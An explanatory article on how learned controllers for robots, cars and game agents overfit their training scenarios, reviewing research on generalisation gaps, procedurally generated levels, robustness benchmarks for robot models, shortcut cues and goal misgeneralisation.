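# Overfitting to training scenarios in autonomous systems, and how varied scenario sets improve generalisation

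## What does it mean for a learned controller to overfit its training scenarios?

Self-driving cars, household robots and drones increasingly run on a learned controller, which research papers call a policy. It is a function, usually a large neural network, that maps what the machine senses to what it does. Engineers fit this function to examples instead of writing it by hand. A function overfits when it matches its examples very closely but does badly on new ones. For a machine that moves, the examples are whole situations, so a controller has overfitted when it handles the situations it trained on but fails in others that a person would consider much the same.

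Suppose engineers train a robot arm to clear dirty dishes into a sink, using only one kitchen. After some weeks it succeeds almost every time. Then they move it to the kitchen next door, where the sink is on the other side, the worktop is dark and the tap is taller, and the arm starts leaving plates on the edge of the counter. The arm still works and the task is the same, but the behaviour it learned depends partly on details of the first kitchen. Even changes of surroundings that are hard to notice may push a controller outside the range that its training data support, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Such failures can also stay hidden for a long time because researchers commonly test robots of this kind in surroundings that match the training data, as *π0.5* (2025), a paper on a household robot, points out.

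The engineers could have trained the arm by imitation learning, in which a person steers it through the task a few hundred times by remote control and an algorithm adjusts the controller until its outputs match the recorded movements. Or they could have used reinforcement learning, in which the arm (usually a simulated copy of it) tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each plate in the sink, while the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In our example, both methods have the same basic problem because all the training data came from one kitchen.

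A scenario is one concrete situation the controller must handle, including the surroundings, the starting state and the behaviour of everyone else involved. For the arm, that means this room, these plates in these positions, and perhaps a person reaching across for a glass. For a car, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario as a traffic interaction of limited duration that depends on the road's geometry, the other road users, the rules and the environment. The scenario distribution gives the probability of each scenario occurring, either in training or in use.

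### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap: average performance on the training scenarios minus average performance on scenarios that the engineers held out from training. Write R(π, s) for the score of controller π in scenario s. With n training scenarios s_1 … s_n and m held-out scenarios t_1 … t_m,

Gap(π) = (1/n) Σ R(π, s_i) − (1/m) Σ R(π, t_j)

If the arm succeeds in 95 of 100 training scenarios and in 60 of 100 held-out ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. With only 100 held-out tests, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the arm's true success rate on such scenarios could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A gap of 35 points is still far too large to be due to chance.

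A controller can have a small gap and still perform badly. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a controller acting at random will tend to have a gap of zero, since it performs equally badly everywhere. An arm that scores 50% in training and 48% on held-out scenarios has a gap of only two points, but it clears fewer dishes than the arm with the gap of 35. The held-out set may also happen to be easier or harder than the training set, which changes the gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at held-out performance first and using the gap as a supplement. The gap is informative only if some scenarios were held out of training. Much of the older work in reinforcement learning tested controllers on exactly the environment they had trained in, where the gap is zero by construction.

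### Why frames are the wrong thing to count

A car that records ten camera frames a second collects a million frames in about 28 hours. If it spends those hours driving up and down the same ten streets, it may have far fewer than a million independent examples.

Closer to ten than to a million. Frames from one street share the same kerbs, the same buildings and the same parked cars, and neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If n observations fall into equal groups of size k, and any two observations in the same group have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth only

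n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Here n is a million and k is 100,000. With ρ = 0.5 the million frames are worth about 20 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.1 about 100. More frames from the same ten streets hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 10/ρ. Learning to drive is not the same as estimating an average, so the formula gives only a sense of scale, but the scale is the point.

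The most obvious redundancy in driving data comes from cars waiting at red lights. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that also handle language, cleans its training data by reducing each run of nearly identical frames to roughly the square root of its length, so 100 frames become 10. This cut the training set by about 15% while preserving coverage of all driving states.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with an unlimited supply of program-generated levels, and trained controllers on anything from 100 levels to the unlimited supply. Every controller got the same 256 million time steps of practice, so only the number of distinct levels varied. Controllers trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000.

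A test can overstate how well a learned system generalises if its scenes were recorded in the same places as the training scenes. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, has 40,000 annotated frames, but they come from 1,000 drives over about 5 square kilometres. No drive appears in both the training and test portions, but *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of the validation frames and 85% of the test frames lie within five metres of a training frame. Some systems that map the road from camera images scored more than 45 points lower, on a 100-point accuracy scale, when the training and test data came from separate streets.

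The same thing happens to systems that plan the car's path, though less dramatically. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) trained each of three planners twice, once on the standard split of the NAVSIM benchmark and once on a split that kept training and test places separate. They then compared the two versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The versions whose training drives had passed most of the test places scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher. For one planner, the advantage was 6.9 points where a training drive had gone the same way and 0.7 points elsewhere. An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues withheld one whole city from training and found no loss, but its test partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original recordings, two planners lost about 11 points in that city. They calculated margins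 of error by resampling whole drives, because scenes from the same drive are not independent.

Whether two scenarios count as separate is a matter of degree. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) measures both how far a test scene is from the nearest training scene and how closely its road layout resembles one in the training set, because a street across town may have the same shape as a training street. The 2,500 simulated kitchens that *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides for training robots also overlap, because they combine 50 floor plans with 50 styles of fixtures, appliances and surfaces. A controller that struggles with unfamiliar textures or floor plans effectively has closer to 50 kitchens to learn from than 2,500.

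### New scenarios, changed mixes and unseen kinds

A single gap can hide quite different failures. To separate them, sort scenarios into kinds, such as dry roads, rain and snow. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying this problem across many fields, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture,

P_train = q_1 P_1 + q_2 P_2 + … + q_D P_D

where P_d is the distribution of scenarios of kind d and q_d is that kind's share. The distribution in use has the same form with shares of its own.

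A controller can still fail when each type of scenario is as common in training as on the road. It may fail at a wet junction it has never seen, for example, because the training set was too small a sample. This is overfitting in the narrow sense, and the gap between performance on training and held-out scenarios measures it fairly, because the two sets differ only by chance.

Distribution shift is any difference between the scenario distribution in training and the one in use. In its milder form, the kinds of scenario stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose a controller succeeds in 98% of dry scenarios and 70% of wet ones. Where 5% of driving is wet, it averages 96.6%. In a city where half the driving is wet, it averages 84%, although its success rate in each kind of weather is unchanged. Because an overall average can hide such a weakness, Koh and colleagues typically judge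 a system under this sort of shift by its performance on the kind of scenario it handles worst.

In the more severe form, the controller encounters a kind of scenario in use that never occurred in training. If the training data contains no snow, nothing in it constrains what the controller does on snow. This form overlaps with a changed mix of scenarios, since a kind may be present in training but so rare that it is effectively missing.

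More varied training data can directly address failures on familiar kinds of scenario. A controller that fails at unfamiliar wet junctions needs to train on more junctions. In *π0.5*, a household robot generally did better in unseen homes as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, with the number of distinct data samples held equal. If the problem is a change in the mix of scenarios, the remedy is to add scenarios of the neglected kinds until the controller is good at each of them. If it succeeds in 98% of dry scenarios and 97% of wet ones, a change in the proportion of wet scenarios hardly affects its average success rate.

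Varied training scenarios cannot directly prepare a controller for snow if nobody has recorded or simulated it. Until engineers add snow to the training set, the controller's success in it depends on whether what it learned in other conditions carries over, which is not guaranteed. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct families of scenarios in which generalising to new members is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. A published gap between performance on training and held-out scenarios therefore means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose the held-out ones.

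### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

How a scenario unfolds depends partly on the controller's own actions, so it is not fixed in advance like an exam question.

Open-loop testing feeds the controller a recording of a human drive and compares the action it proposes at each moment with what the driver did. The proposed action has no effect on the next frame, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop testing, the action takes effect and changes what the controller sees next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable but cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Closed-loop tests can measure all three, but safety confines them to simulation, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).

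Accumulated errors can take a controller outside its training data even on the street where it was trained. A controller might learn by imitating a careful driver who always kept within 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong and ends up 40 centimetres off, it has no recordings of the road from that position or of anyone steering back, because the driver never had to. Its next action is close to a guess. A bad guess moves the car further out, where the recordings are even less useful, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

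*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests by the distribution of states on which they score the controller. An open-loop test uses states produced by the expert's actions, while a closed-loop test uses states produced by the controller's own actions. The controller therefore causes the distribution shift between the two. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is less affected by this shift because it encounters the results of its own mistakes during training, though only in the training scenarios.

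The choice of test can change how systems rank. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same systems. For seven systems, it compared the traditional open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, with a closed-loop driving score from the CARLA simulator. A perfect predictor would give a rank correlation of −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. The actual correlation was −0.36, which could easily be chance. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score.

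A newer open-loop measure, the NAVSIM score, matches closed-loop results much better. It rates a planned four-second path on collisions, staying on the road and progress, among other things. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. Some rankings still differed, including that of one very cautious system, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, where slow driving is penalised. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations that compound over time explain part of the remaining mismatch. This is plausible, but eight systems are too few to establish it.

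### The long tail

Public roads produce a great many kinds of scenario that are missing or nearly missing from the training data. Each kind is rare, but there are so many that together they occur often enough to be a serious obstacle. They are called the long tail.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the lane, a loose horse, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each occurs independently about once in 100,000 kilometres. A car will then meet one of them about every 100 kilometres. A recording of 100,000 kilometres will contain one example of each kind on average, but by chance it will miss about 370 kinds entirely. Recording ten times the distance would capture nearly every kind, with about ten examples of each, but would require another 900,000 kilometres of mostly ordinary traffic. Real driving is harder to cover because it also includes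 far rarer situations.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lamarck's Driving School* that common, low-risk cases dominate recorded driving, and Xu and colleagues argue that adding more of them brings rapidly diminishing returns. They judge a scenario's value by how much it improves the controller's performance, so a scenario loses its value once the controller has mastered it. They therefore do not conclude that engineers should simply collect rare scenarios.

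## How strongly do controllers memorise the scenarios they train on?

The cleanest measurements of memorisation come from video games. A program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs, so researchers can vary the number of training levels while keeping everything else the same. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small networks, so their exact counts are out of date, but the same pattern of memorisation appears in robot models from 2025 and 2026.

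### Counting levels in CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built, a character starts at the far left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A single number, the seed, determines each level, so the experimenters knew exactly which levels a controller had seen. They trained eight controllers on fixed sets of levels and gave a ninth a new level at every attempt, about two million levels in all. Then they tested each controller on its training levels and on new ones from the same generator, with 10,000 attempts for each score.

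The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a simple three-layer network and for a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
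| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all the training levels but failed on a third of new ones. The thresholds of 4,000 and 16,000 levels mentioned earlier apply to the simple network. The deeper network had almost closed the gap between training and new levels at 4,000. It did clearly better than the simple network on new levels when trained on 500 or more, although a more powerful network might be expected to memorise more. The number of scenarios needed therefore depends on the controller as well as the task.

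The task affects memorisation just as much. In a second game, the controller navigated random mazes while seeing only the cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to reduce overfitting without adding levels. With the training set fixed at 500 levels, penalising large network weights, switching off parts of the network at random, and covering random patches of the image each helped. Replacing some of the controller's actions with random ones helped more than any of these. A random action moves the character off the path it would otherwise have repeated, so this method may work partly by creating new situations inside old levels.

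In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained each controller for 200 million time steps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Controllers overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In some games, the gap with 500 training levels was small only because the controller played badly on both training and test levels.

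### Why training scores rose

When engineers add examples to a training set, the score on that set normally falls because the network has more to fit. In CoinRun, the simple network's training score fell from 99.5% to about 89%. In many Procgen games, however, training scores began to rise again once the set was large enough.

In a harder version of CoinRun, several coins lie scattered over platforms patrolled by monsters. The average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 13.8 with about 100,000 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9.

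Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, and a controller learns little from a level in which it never reaches a reward. It can more or less memorise 100 levels, but 1,600 are too many to memorise and perhaps too few to teach skills that transfer between levels. A very large set contains many easy levels and many slightly harder ones, so a jump learned in an easy level also helps in difficult ones, including those in the training set. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect.

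Another test in the same paper removed almost all the variety. The controller always played the levels in the same order, advancing when it succeeded and returning to the first level when it failed. Most controllers became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the controllers had learned almost nothing general about the games.

### When people design the test levels

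In CoinRun and Procgen, one generator produced both the training and the test levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) examined how controllers perform on human-designed levels. For each of four arcade games, they wrote a level generator with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, then tested the trained controllers on generated levels and on five human-designed ones.

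A controller trained on a single human-designed level of Zelda, a dungeon game, scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. It scored between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four human-designed levels, and on three of them it did worse than a controller pressing buttons at random. A controller trained on four of the levels scored high on all four, but only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

Controllers trained on generated levels did much better in some games than in others. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging fireballs, a controller trained on difficult generated levels earned 63% of the maximum score on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, a digging game, the figures were 28% on generated levels and 10% to 20% on human-designed ones. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the best controller won 57% of difficult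 generated levels and none of the human-designed ones.

To see why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels for each game and mapped them together with the human-designed levels by how similar their layouts were. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell among the generated ones. The human-designed Boulderdash levels all lay far away, because the generator produced irregular caves while people had drawn more regular open spaces. One human-designed Frogs level had a river in the starting row, which the difficult Frogs generator could not produce despite its enormous number of possible levels. The controller also failed on the other four Frogs levels, which resembled some of the generated ones, and the researchers could not explain why. The link between similarity and transfer is suggestive at best, because the study covered only four games and the good Solarfox result came from a single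 training run.

Results on Frogs also provide some evidence for the curriculum explanation. A controller trained only on full-difficulty levels never learned to win. The controller that reached a 57% win rate started with the easiest levels, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

### Robots that follow written instructions

These controllers all learned by reinforcement learning, but most of today's general-purpose robot models learn mainly by imitation, which can also depend on variety. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* that, in two Procgen games, the diversity of the recorded demonstrations mattered more than how well the demonstrator had played.

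A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Engineers typically start with a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, train it further on recordings of robots, and then adjust it with demonstrations of the tasks they care about. These models are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Recent models succeed on it more than 90% of the time.

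That figure is close to a training score. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as the training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to notice. A robot that had memorised the tasks could score almost as well as one that understood them.

Two extensions of LIBERO from October 2025 therefore change the scenes on purpose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors one at a time. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for three of the models tested.

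| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others are large. The camera may move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene, so part of the drop under camera changes reflects a difficult test. The drop also depends on the robot's hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm, so its view stays much the same wherever the main camera is. A version trained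 without the wrist camera scored 16.8% under camera changes, compared with 59.7% for the version with it.

The layout row mixes two kinds of change. Adding unfamiliar objects to the tabletop had little effect on several models' performance, which suggests they could pick out the right object among distractions. Moving the target object reduced their performance much more. These models seem to have learned where the object usually is as well as what it looks like.

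Changes also make each other worse. If a new camera view and image noise acted independently, OpenVLA-OFT should keep the same fraction of its success under noise whether or not the camera had moved. That would give 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1, or about 47%. In general, independence means that

s(both) × s(neither) = s(first) × s(second)

where s is the success rate under the changes in brackets. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each combination of six kinds of change and found that the left side was consistently smaller. A model's scores under single changes therefore give too rosy a picture of what it will do when several things change at once, as they normally do in a new home.

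### Repeating a familiar movement

Watching what a robot does when it fails gives better evidence of memorisation than a low success rate alone, because the robot might see a changed scene correctly and still handle it clumsily.

Zhou and colleagues told a model to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot arm picked up the soup. When they removed the object, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These tests are slightly unfair, because no demonstration had shown the robot what to do when a task is impossible or an instruction makes no sense.

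The test by Fei and colleagues avoids this problem. They changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, so the robot could have followed it. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they examined the robot carried out the original task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. This also explains why new wording did relatively little harm to some models. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all. A model can ignore the instruction without performing worse in training if each scene always comes with the same task.

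In LIBERO-PRO's main position test, objects swap places. π0 failed completely in all four groups of tasks, and its successor π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time on average. Both scored above 90% when only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instructions changed. However, a robot that repeats its training movements would also do well on those tests.

π0.5 scored about 1% on the benchmark when the task itself changed, but that result needs correction. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found in *RageVLA* that the software commonly used to run the benchmark reads the instruction from a file name that never changes, so a model may receive the old instruction while the scoring program checks for the new goal. In an independent rerun that supplied the new instruction, π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time, which is still far below 90%. The rerun comes from an online discussion thread and nobody has formally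 reviewed it. Because of the same flaw, some published scores for new wording may come from runs that used the old wording.

π0.5 also does more than replay stored movements. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object along the table in steps of 7 cm and ran 200 trials at each distance. π0.5 succeeded in every trial with the object in its usual place, in 91% after a shift of 7 cm, and in about 60% after 14 cm. It succeeded in 10% at 28 cm and in none at 35 cm, even when the object was still within reach. An arm that only replayed its path would miss an object 14 cm away, so π0.5 evidently adjusts to what it sees, but only close to the situations it trained on. In the earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond about 14 cm.

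*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures on real robots. π0.5 and another model, OTTER, learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm, and did both almost perfectly. Both models failed when asked to rotate the banana, although their training had included the movement and the object. The data contained only these two pairings, so the models could succeed in training without separating the movement from the object. A model that processed the two separately did transfer the skill, so the limited data made the failure possible but not inevitable.

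### What varied training repaired

Fei and colleagues also generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, textures, wording, noise and extra objects, and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.6%.

| What changes in the test | Added to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Other viewpoints | 55.6 | 92.8 |
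| Image noise | Other noise settings | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout of the objects | Extra objects, but no moved targets | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | Other wordings | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background textures | Other textures | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Lighting | Other lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | Nothing | 21.7 | 30.3 |

The 37-point gain under camera changes is the most impressive result, but the same software pipeline produced the training and test scenes. The researchers separated the two sets by, for instance, using different textures and noise settings and placing the training cameras 5 degrees away from the test cameras. The model therefore does not train on the exact test scenes, but it does train on the same kinds of change, at nearly the same angles, in the same simulator. In this respect the experiment resembles CoinRun, where the new levels came from the same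 generator as the training levels. It does not answer the harder question that Justesen and colleagues asked about levels from other sources.

The last row gives a rough idea of how far the benefit spreads. Fei and colleagues trained the robot arm with new camera angles but no new starting poses. Its success rate from new starting poses rose by less than nine points, to only 30%.

*MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports a similar gain for a different model. The model succeeded in 73.1% of LIBERO-Plus trials when trained on the standard demonstrations and in 82.7% when the training mix included LIBERO-Plus data. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the improvement. The training and test scenes again came from the same source.

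Singh and Kanjilal went further with RageVLA, a robot model they built for this purpose. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and described the gripper's path relative to the object it was handling. If the object moves, the path can then move and turn with it:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

RageVLA's developers placed objects and furniture at random positions, moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and wrote 20 alternative wordings for each instruction. A simulator replayed every new demonstration and discarded those that failed, which left about 133,000 for training. RageVLA also has a separate vision component that gives the controller a list of objects and their positions, so the controller does not have to work these out from the image.

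The next table compares success rates on LIBERO-PRO, in per cent, averaged over its four groups of tasks.

| What changes | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the objects | 96 | 72 |
| Objects swap places | 21 | 59 |
| Wording of the instruction | 96 | 93 |
| The task | 1, or 26 with the new instruction | 52 |
| The surroundings | 53 | 86 |

RageVLA improved most where its training data varied. When the target object was moved 28 cm from its usual place in one direction, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of trials and π0.5 in 10.5%. RageVLA did worse than π0.5 when objects changed appearance, and its training had not varied their colours or textures. On the original LIBERO tasks it succeeded 96% of the time, slightly below the best models.

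Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA had simply memorised more movements. They gave each object in its list the position of another object and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the familiar layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. False positions would have had little effect on a controller that was replaying a movement for a scene it recognised, so RageVLA was evidently using the listed positions.

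RageVLA's training scenes did not come from LIBERO-PRO's generator, and its developers say they never used the benchmark's layouts. This makes the test somewhat more independent than the one in LIBERO-Plus. However, training and test share the same simulator and objects, and random placement over the whole table can produce any of the swapped layouts. The vision component learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator and recognises only LIBERO's objects. The developers did not test the varied data and the vision component separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The results come from one training run, in simulation only.

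As in CoinRun, a better controller can generalise better from the same scenarios. Newer models have improved on LIBERO-Plus without added variation in their training data. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4% success under camera changes for a model trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations, close to the 92.8% that Fei and colleagues reached with their added data. *ΔWAM* (2026), also trained on the official demonstrations, reached 96.2% with new starting poses for the robot, although new viewpoints and large scene rearrangements remained difficult.

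## Why do controllers learn the wrong cue even from thousands of scenarios?

A controller can still learn the wrong cue after training on enough CoinRun levels to eliminate its generalisation gap. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, so running to the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward, however many of these levels the controller trains on. The right-hand end is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct action in the training scenarios but not in general.

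### Two cues and the scenarios that separate them

A controller could follow either of two simple rules, "go to the coin" or "go to the right-hand end". Suppose it scores 1 for collecting the coin and 0 for missing it, and p is the share of training levels in which the coin is not at the right-hand end.

| Where the coin lies | Share of training levels | Score of "go to the coin" | Score of "go to the right-hand end" |
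|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 1 − p | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhere else | p | 1 | 0 |
| Training average | | 1 | 1 − p |

When p is zero, the wrong rule does not lower the training score, whether there are 100 levels or 100,000. The generalisation gap is also zero, because the held-out levels come from the same generator and have their coins in the same place. The score drops only in use, to 0.5 if half the coins then lie elsewhere.

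A small p may not be enough to rule out the wrong rule, which still scores 0.99 in training at p = 1%. Training never quite reaches the best possible score, so a controller within a percentage point of it could be following either rule. If the training set is small and fixed, the controller might also follow the wrong rule and memorise the few exceptions. Even so, 500 levels with p = 2% include about ten that favour the coin over the right-hand end, while 100,000 levels with p = 0 include none.

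### Going to the wrong place competently

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on the game CoinRun with the coin at the end of each level, then moved it to random positions. The controllers generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the controller keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

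A success rate can hide this, because a character that runs to the end of the level will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a controller trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline controller. The small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the controller went for the moved coin far more often, and randomising a larger share helped further. The training positions also did not need to cover the whole level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a controller trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level then collected coins anywhere in it.

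Mazes required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a controller to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around that corner. The controller kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

It is also hard to tell which wrong cue a controller has learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the CoinRun results equally well, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. It walked through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which supports "go right". A second network, trained alongside the controller to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The two networks therefore learned different wrong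 cues from the same levels.

Designers also cannot safely guess which cue a controller will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another controller to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 controllers to reach objects of a fixed colour and shape, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one a controller would choose more often. Nothing in training had rewarded a consistent ranking.

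Brown and Young also trained many of the controllers in two stages with different target objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, the controller developed a much weaker preference for the second target's new colour than it otherwise would have. The experiments used small networks in simple mazes, but they suggest that adding better scenarios late in training may not fully remove a cue learned early.

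### How rare can the exceptions be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how large p has to be. They built three maze games and varied p, the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a plausible substitute required different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then tested the controllers mostly on levels of this kind.

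When training levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, the share of levels that had to break the usual pattern depended on the game. If the cheese was usually in a corner, controllers kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10% exceptions, but 1% was enough if the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

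The researchers also proved a version of the argument from the table. Suppose training counts as successful when the controller scores within a set margin of the best possible score. If the share of exceptions in the training mix is no larger than that margin, a controller that pursues the substitute can count as successfully trained. The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

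Rare exceptions can have more influence if training repeats them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels with high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best achievable score. A controller that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so these methods find the exceptions without anyone labelling them. In the corner game, all the methods succeeded when 1% of levels were exceptions, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest version worked in every game at every non-zero share of exceptions tested.

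That version calculated the exact best score for each level, which is possible in a small maze but not in city traffic. Without this calculation, the method had to estimate the best score from the controller's own attempts. In the keys-and-chests game, the controller rarely happened to score highly in the exceptions, so the estimates were too low and the method did worse than random selection. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels, where designers may have thought about it least.

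### Causal confusion in driving

In imitation learning, anything that coincides with the expert's actions can become a cue, including the effects of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes. A controller that sees the dashboard can fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after it brakes. An identical controller with the dashboard masked has to watch for pedestrians instead, so it performs better despite having less information.

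De Haan and colleagues tested this in several standard control tasks and video games by giving controllers the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action is a good predictor of the next. In Pong, the controller trained with the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the one trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game. During play, the previous action is the controller's own instead of the expert's, so copying it prolongs mistakes.

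The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video-game city. A controller given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but needed more human interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The results varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

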